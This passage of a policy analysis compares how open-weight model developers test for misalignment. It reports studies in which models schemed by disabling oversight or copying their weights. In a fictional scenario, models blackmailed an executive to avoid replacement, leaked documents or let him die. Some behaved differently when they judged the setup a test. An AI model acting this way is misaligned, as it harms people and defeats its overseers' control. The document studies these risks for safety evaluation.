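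Google measures whether a model could pursue a hidden goal, rather than whether it has one. It uses two levels of "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. At the first level, the model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that Google could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control without further safeguards. As a safeguard, Google proposes an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. At the second level, the model could undermine control even with such a monitor, and Google says safeguards for this level are a subject of research.

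This is sensible for the same reason as Meta's similar approach to Muse Spark. But Google cannot make anyone run a monitor on an open model, so the limit for open weights would have to be the first level instead of the second, which Google uses as the limit for hosted models.

Google has released open-weight models under the name Gemma since 2024. The June 2024 model card for Gemma 2 included a test of self-proliferation, in which the model had to acquire resources, run code and work with remote systems. The 27-billion-parameter version succeeded in one of ten challenges. Although the test measured capability, Google had published a loss-of-control result for an open release before its framework had a section on deceptive alignment.

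Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, a month after Google added that section. Its model card describes tests for child safety, harmful content and harmful stereotypes, and separate internal tests to inform the release decision. Google said in its launch announcement that it had also checked whether the model could help create harmful substances, because its scientific skills had improved, and that the risk was low. None of the named subjects concerns a model that evades oversight.

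A reasonable explanation is that Gemma models are small, and Google says it matches the intensity of its tests to a model's capabilities. A small model that trails Gemini, Google's hosted family, is unlikely to reach a level of stealth that Gemini has not reached. Meta made the same argument for Muse Glimmer, and in both cases the argument does not cover the model's tendencies. The EU's compute threshold would not have led Google to do more either, since Gemma 3 was trained with less than a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

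Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated again on 17 April 2026, still begins from capability levels at which a frontier model could cause severe harm. Weaknesses in such frameworks are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every developer it graded a score below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". It called mitigations for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", since developers mostly described research they hoped to do.

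### xAI's numerical limit and the Grok weights

xAI did give a number. In the risk management framework that it dated 20 August 2025, it argued that specific loss-of-control scenarios are hard to describe but that tendencies such as deception make the danger greater. It therefore set a limit on a propensity: a model should lie in fewer than half of the scenarios in MASK, the honesty benchmark that Meta also uses. Measured by lies, this is slightly stricter than Meta's limit, which permits up to 60%.

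The limit is easy to check, unlike Google's levels, and it applies to a model's behaviour whatever its capabilities. It is also very lenient. A model can lie nearly half the time under pressure and still pass, which is a strange standard for trustworthiness. xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4 in August 2025 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 that November. On 1,000 scenarios, the 95% margin of error for the later figure is about three percentage points, so the true rate could have been above the limit. The newer model scored worse and still passed, which is a weakness of any rule that checks only whether a score is within a limit.

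Both of those models were hosted. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, before it had a framework. On 23 August 2025, three days after the date on its new framework, it published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model in 2024. The page for the weights has instructions for downloading and running the model but no MASK score.

In March 2025, *The MASK Benchmark* had already reported that Grok 2, a closely related model, lied in 63% of scenarios, the highest rate among the models tested. The test may have used a different version or different instructions from those xAI would have chosen, and xAI may have intended its limit for new products, not for an old model it was giving away. But 63% is too far above the limit to be explained by sampling error. If xAI had applied its criterion to the open release, it would have needed either a much better result of its own or a reason to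 proceed anyway.

That release probably did little harm, since Grok 2.5 was an old model and stronger open ones were available. But it shows why a limit should specify which releases it covers, because a company that sees releasing open weights as giving away last year's technology may not think of it as a deployment.

### Reports that the public may not see

For models with systemic risk, the Code could produce the evidence that is missing from the public record of most open releases. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. But signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective. They do not have to publish a summary for a model if they can show that it is similarly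 safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

Mistral could therefore have tested Large 4 for deception, resistance to shutdown and power-seeking, sent detailed results to Brussels and met every obligation without telling the people who download the model. It could also have concluded that the model was outside the class and run none of those tests. Someone with only the weights and the announcement cannot distinguish the two cases.

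Confidentiality has advantages. Developers may report embarrassing results more candidly to a regulator than to customers and competitors. Publishing complete test scenarios would also make the tests less useful, because later models could learn to recognise them, as Muse Spark seems to have done with public benchmarks.

These advantages are weaker for open weights, because whoever runs the model supervises it, rather than the regulator. To decide how closely to supervise Large 4, a bank that runs it on its own servers needs to know how often the model ignored restrictions or misreported its work in testing. A developer could publish those rates, along with the number of trials and how often the model appeared to recognise a test, and send the test scenarios only to the AI Office.

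## What outside testers and reviewers have found

Outside testers have checked open-weight models for behaviour that most developers' documents leave out, such as blackmail, leaking secrets and lying under pressure. They found high rates of harmful behaviour in several models, though in invented situations designed to elicit it. Other reviewers have graded developers' safety work, but most score the release of weights and the risk of misalignment separately, so their grades rarely show how a developer handles the two together.

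### From Apollo's scheming tests to the blackmail scenario

Apollo Research tested six models for scheming in December 2024. It gave each model a goal, often with strong encouragement to pursue it, and let it find evidence that its developers wanted something else. Five of the six schemed in at least one test, for example by trying to disable their oversight or to copy what appeared to be their own weights to another server. One of the five was Llama 3.1 405B, the only open-weight model in the study, which Meta had released five months earlier.

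The study is now mainly of historical interest, because all six models are old. It showed that an open model, Llama, could recognise scheming as a way to reach a goal the testers had given it, but not that Llama had a goal of its own.

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment (Lynch et al., 2025) that put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the model no harmless way to protect its goal, then counted how often it resorted to blackmail. Meta's agentic misalignment test uses the same idea.

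Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's hosted model, blackmailed a fictional executive named Kyle in 96% of runs, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. Llama 4 Maverick, which is also open-weight, did not blackmail him in the original scenario, but did in 12% of runs after the researchers adapted the scenario. DeepSeek-R1's rate was therefore much closer to Claude Opus 4's than to that of the other open-weight model.

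The study also showed how much the results might depend on whether a model thinks it is being tested. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

### What a rerun with newer open models found

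*From 8B to Frontier*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, repeated the experiment with 22 models from nine developers. It also tested ten of the models on two of Anthropic's other scenarios. In one, the model can leak confidential documents. In the other, it can cancel the emergency call that would save the executive, who is trapped in an overheating server room. Each model had 100 runs under each set of instructions, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The table gives some of the results from runs without added instructions about safety or monitoring.

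| Model | Weights | Blackmails | Leaks documents | Lets the executive die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 99% | 54% | 91% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 71% | Not given | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Ministral 8B | Open | 18% | 98% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 95% | 97% | 86% |
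| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as badly as the DeepSeek models, so keeping the weights private does not make a model behave well. A model's results in one scenario also did not predict its results in another. Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, looked far safer than Kimi K2.6 in the blackmail test but leaked documents almost every time.

Size does not explain the differences either. An earlier study, *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, found that Gemma 3 12B blackmailed 28% of the time and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B 3% of the time. In *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, xplorer1 attributes such differences to how well each developer's safety training worked. If that is right, a developer cannot infer how a model will behave from the fact that it is smaller or weaker than another, which is what Meta did for Muse Glimmer.

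Instructions made a large difference to some models. A system prompt instruction not to jeopardise human safety cut the blackmail rate of V4 Flash, DeepSeek's cheaper model, from 95% to 10%. The same instruction lowered V4 Pro's rate only from 99% to 64%. It worked much better on V4 Pro in the other two scenarios, reducing leaks from 54% to 12% and deaths from 91% to between 10% and 13%. It had no useful effect on the older DeepSeek Chat, which went from 72% to 74%.

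Adding three lines that encouraged Ministral to use all available information, including personal information, raised its blackmail rate from 18% to 68%. A company could write something similar in a prompt for a sales assistant without intending any harm. Companies that download DeepSeek's V4 write their own system prompts, but DeepSeek's documents for the model do not warn them about this sensitivity to wording.

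The study's data only partly support its conclusion that DeepSeek's default behaviour has worsened with each generation. It bases this on the blackmail rate, which rose from 72% for DeepSeek Chat to 94% for V3.2, 95% for V4 Flash and 99% for V4 Pro. The first increase is too large to be chance, but with 100 runs per model, the later ones could be. V4 Flash and V4 Pro also belong to the same generation.

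The study also suggests that V4 Pro hides its leaking from overseers. The model leaked in 65% of runs when the prompt said a compliance team would review its actions, and in 87% when it said nobody would. But it leaked in only 54% when the prompt did not mention monitoring. If V4 Pro were holding back because it was being watched, it should have leaked less under review than when monitoring wasn't mentioned. It may instead have taken the statement that nobody would review its actions as permission to leak.

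### The attempt to repeat the test on gpt-oss

Outside testers had less success with OpenAI's open models. Guive (2025), in *GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model*, ran a version of the blackmail scenario. Grok 4, Kimi K2 and a Qwen model produced blackmail, but gpt-oss did not. More than half the time, gpt-oss did not stay in its assigned role and instead continued the email log in the voices of the company's employees.

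Guive then showed gpt-oss the same material, told it that this was an alignment evaluation, and asked what response the testers hoped to provoke. It could not identify it. Guive therefore attributed the lack of blackmail to the model's failure to understand the scenario rather than to good values. He also asked o3 and o4-mini the same question. o3 identified the affair as leverage on its first attempt, and o4-mini did so on its second.

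The test setup might also explain the result. A commenter, Kei, pointed out that o3 and o4-mini had also often confused the characters in Anthropic's original study, until the researchers changed the scenario. OpenAI may have trained all these models in a way that makes this format confusing to them. Guive planned to try the same changes on gpt-oss but still expected it to fail.

Incorrect settings are another possible cause. In his August 2025 review *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many early users had configured gpt-oss badly. Whoever runs an open model chooses its settings, so its performance can vary from one host to another. The same problem could affect the results of *From 8B to Frontier*, which used models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies. Testers of open models should report the host and settings, and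 ideally repeat any surprising result on their own copy.

Whatever the cause, if the model misunderstands a test, the result is not evidence about the model's tendencies. The result does suggest that gpt-oss would have been poor at this sort of blackmail in September 2025. Someone who gave it a clearer prompt or further training might get a different result.

### Why these tests cannot confirm or exclude a hidden goal

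A high blackmail rate does not prove that a model has a hidden goal, because the scenario supplies the motive. The testers give the model a goal, threaten to replace it, and put information in its inbox that it could use to prevent this. The model may be pursuing the goal they assigned, or continuing the story as the details seem to suggest. Either would matter to a company that uses the model as an agent, since real work can also involve conflicts and temptations.

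*From 8B to Frontier* also tested models with no conflict between their goal and the company's plans, leaving only the threat of replacement. DeepSeek Chat still blackmailed in 24% of runs, while much smaller models did so in 0–1%. DeepSeek Chat thus acted to preserve itself even though no assigned goal required it. That tendency is worrying, but the model showed it openly in a story about an AI facing replacement, and it remains unclear whether it would behave this way in other settings.

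A low rate of misaligned behavior in a test does not prove that a model is aligned. Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses described the scenario as a test, and a commenter suggested that recognizing the test might explain the very low rates of the newest Claude and GPT models. The study's author agreed that a more realistic prompt would be worth trying. Even if a model does not recognize the test, zero cases in 100 independent runs rule out only rates above about 3% for that scenario and prompt.

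The coding model from earlier sections, which plants a security hole in one of every thousand programs, could pass all three scenarios. None of them involves writing a program, and the model's goal gives it no reason to blackmail anyone.

A reader of the first blackmail study proposed using linear probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal computations, to check whether a model considers blackmail without writing it down. This would be most useful for models that never blackmail, because it could distinguish those that never consider it from those that consider it but don't do it. Outsiders could run these probes on the smaller open models with a single graphics processor, but not on Claude or GPT-5.5, because their weights are private.

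### What the British and American institutes test

Government testers have concentrated on what open models can do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to carry out cyberattacks and whether its safeguards prevented this (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop attacks when the testers asked.

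Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models reached that stage in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

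The model completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

Other assessments also measured capabilities. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. UK AISI compared the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI also found V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek estimated that the model was three to six months behind in reasoning.

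These results are useful for judging misuse, and they put an upper limit on some of the damage a misaligned model could do. They do not measure how often Kimi K3 would attack a network without being asked. Testers could measure this on the simulated network by giving the model an ordinary maintenance task, leaving the weaknesses in place and counting how often it exploited them.

### The AI Safety Index

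The best-known grades for developers come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven independent experts graded the companies in the domains they knew, using evidence the institute had collected on 37 indicators across six domains. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a numerical scale where an F is 0 and an A is 4. The table omits two domains, governance and information sharing.

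| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

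Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, had the highest safety score, 2.66. Meta's score rose from 1.10 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), while DeepSeek's fell from 1.02. The reviewers called Meta's new provisions on loss of control a constructive attempt but judged such efforts across the industry "entirely inadequate". They said Mistral's leaders play down or dismiss severe risks.

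The grades for OpenAI, Google and Meta are weak evidence about their open models. The risk assessment domain covers each company's flagship, which for these three was a hosted model (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark). OpenAI's C+ therefore does not cover the tests of gpt-oss. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their flagships, so their grades are more relevant. The institute found no published assessment of biological, cyber or AI research risks for DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3. Moonshot, which makes the leading open model, is not in the index.

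The institute considers open weights in two places. Under "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", it records whether anyone can train the safety measures out of a model, and notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no safeguards against this. Under user privacy, it treats published weights as an advantage because people can run the model without sharing their data. It covers misalignment in the domains on risk assessment and existential safety. Reviewers can connect these subjects, but no indicator covers whether a company tested a model's own behavior more carefully because it could not withdraw the weights after release.

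The index also contains independent results on how models behave. The institute used six tests from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Three measure conduct: lying under pressure (MASK), deception in text-based games (Machiavelli), and needlessly harmful actions in text adventures (TextQuests). The other three measure resistance to attacks, refusal of dangerous virology questions, and overconfidence. The table gives the three conduct scores, their average (calculated from the institute's figures), and the institute's own average of all six tests. Lower scores are better throughout.

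| Model | Weights | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests | Average of these three | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | Open | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 37.8 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 48.1 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 31.3 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 42.8 | 57.7 |

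GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same on the conduct tests but 20 points apart on the institute's overall average. Most of the gap comes from the misuse tests, where GLM was easier to attack and refused hardly any of the virology questions. The gap therefore does not show that GLM is far more deceptive than Claude.

The open-weight model Mistral Large 3 lied in 58.6% of the MASK scenarios, giving it an honesty score of 41.4%. That is almost the same as the invented model Birch's score and just above Meta's illustrative minimum of 40%. Mistral Large 3 would fail xAI's limit, which allows a model to lie in fewer than half of the scenarios.

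The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice, so DeepSeek's F for risk assessment does not prove that the company ran no tests. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

### Ratings of the safety frameworks

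SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades what companies promise in their safety frameworks on 65 criteria. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means the company follows it in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In July 2025, Anthropic had the highest overall score at 35%. Meta scored 22%, up from 14% the year before, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

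SaferAI has since updated its ratings, and Meta has replaced the framework that scored 22%, so the old score doesn't reflect Meta's current thresholds for loss of control. Even a current score would be hard to apply to an open release, because it combines a company's governance, risk analysis and safeguards. Two frameworks could receive the same score even if only one set a stricter limit for published weights.

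*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a median score of 18% for the frameworks. One that combined the best practice of any company on every criterion would score 54%. Developers could improve a lot by copying one another, especially in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. But copying would not give them rules that no company has written, such as a lower tolerance for misaligned conduct in open models.

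METR compared safety policies and described their common elements without grading them. It found capability thresholds in nine policies, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, and measures to secure model weights in 11. The second count shows how widely these policies assume that a company will keep its weights private. An open release lets anyone use a model outside the developer's control, which is what securing the weights prevents thieves from doing.

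An early review by LCFI, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, also treated openness as a security problem. LCFI gave Meta's safety policies 48% and said that Meta lost points mainly on securing weights and on preventing and monitoring misuse. It linked both weaknesses to Meta's strong support for open source. LCFI was concerned about what people might do with the models rather than how the models might behave on their own.

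The *International AI Safety Report 2026* aims to summarise the scientific evidence, and the series makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report does not grade companies. Its findings on evaluation awareness and the lack of outside checks before release, described earlier, help explain why a developer's assurance is weak evidence, but they are not a verdict on any particular model.

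### Zvi Mowshowitz on gpt-oss, Meta and DeepSeek

Zvi, a blogger who reviews new models, thought better of OpenAI's testing than of its decision to release. He wrote that "someone is at least attempting to take this seriously" and considered malicious fine-tuning a mandatory part of testing open models. He also approved of the two questions OpenAI asked before the release, provided that a different answer would really have stopped the release.

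He was less convinced by OpenAI's answer that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models in biology. He thought the improvement over existing open models looked substantial on at least one biology test. Like OpenAI's own researchers, he worried that a series of small increases could add up.

In August 2025, Zvi directed his harshest criticism at Meta and DeepSeek. He said that neither visibly considered what an attacker might turn a model into, and that after a quick evaluation at best they "irrevocably ship and see what happens". DeepSeek's documents for V4 still fit his description. Meta has since promised to test what attackers could turn the models under its framework into, but it reported no such tests for Muse Glimmer.

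Zvi still called the release of gpt-oss a huge mistake, mainly because he expected Chinese developers to catch up faster by distilling the models' reasoning. This concern about competition led him to point out a misalignment risk, which is that developers who build on gpt-oss need not follow OpenAI in leaving the reasoning untrained. Their models may then learn to hide misbehaviour, and OpenAI cannot prevent it.

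This brief remark connects open release and misalignment more directly than any indicator in the AI Safety Index. The Center for AI Policy came close to making this connection when it criticised Meta's 2025 framework, which Meta wrote with open releases in mind, for covering only misuse.

### The case for concentrating on misuse

Several experts thought OpenAI's focus on misuse was reasonable for gpt-oss. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose views Zvi reports, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. He saw about a 25% chance that people would later consider the model High risk, but thought releasing it made the world safer on balance. David Manheim, who generally opposes open release of the most advanced models, said OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar". He thought gpt-oss was unlikely to help a bioterrorist much more than existing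 services could.

Their judgement assumes that people who misuse open models are a more urgent danger than the models themselves, which are currently too weak to cause a catastrophe alone. Evidence from August and September 2025 supported this. Even after Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to hack, it could not complete a simulated network attack, and Guive could not get it to understand a blackmail plot. A developer with limited time would sensibly address misuse before misalignment.

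Kimi K3's result makes this argument weaker for newer models. If it completes the simulated attack in one of ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is

1 − 0.9^22 = 90%.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and real networks have defenders, but a developer can no longer assume that an open model will fail every time.

Limited capability also offers little protection against smaller harms. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone, which *From 8B to Frontier* initially attributed to a lack of ability. But the same model leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs, and Ministral 8B did so in 98%. Leaking them takes very little skill, just an email to the wrong person, so a capability test would not have ruled it out for even the smallest models in the study.

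A released model's tendencies matter to most companies that download it, because they want it to work properly and will often use it much as the developer released it. A defender of misuse testing could object that anyone can retrain the model, so an attacker can turn even an honest one into a blackmailing agent. That is true, but most companies have no reason to do this. For them, the difference between V4 Flash's 95% and its 10% with a safety instruction is important, and the developer is in the best position to warn them before they start using the model.

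One of the AI Safety Index's reviewers doubted that alignment should be the main safety strategy. The reviewer argued that the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, happened where alignment worked "too well", because models flattered users or complied with malicious requests. That is a good reason not to spend the whole testing budget on scheming. But flattery is also an unintended tendency, as the GPT-4o update showed, and tests that use malicious fine-tuning would not reveal it.

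Some people also defend open release because it makes independent testing possible. Outsiders have found much that DeepSeek's documents omit. However, *From 8B to Frontier* tested all its models, including Claude and Gemini, through an online service, so these tests did not need published weights. Published weights do let testers examine a model's internal computations and repeat a test years later on exactly the same version. A company can retire a hosted model before anyone has checked a disputed result.

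Those are real benefits, but experiments that need only ordinary access can happen before the weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results on 23 July, while the weights were still private. Testing three scenarios with five sets of instructions, 100 times per combination, takes 1,500 runs, a modest number for a hosted model. Moonshot or an outside group could have done them in the 11 days between the launch and 27 July, when a bad result could still have delayed the release.
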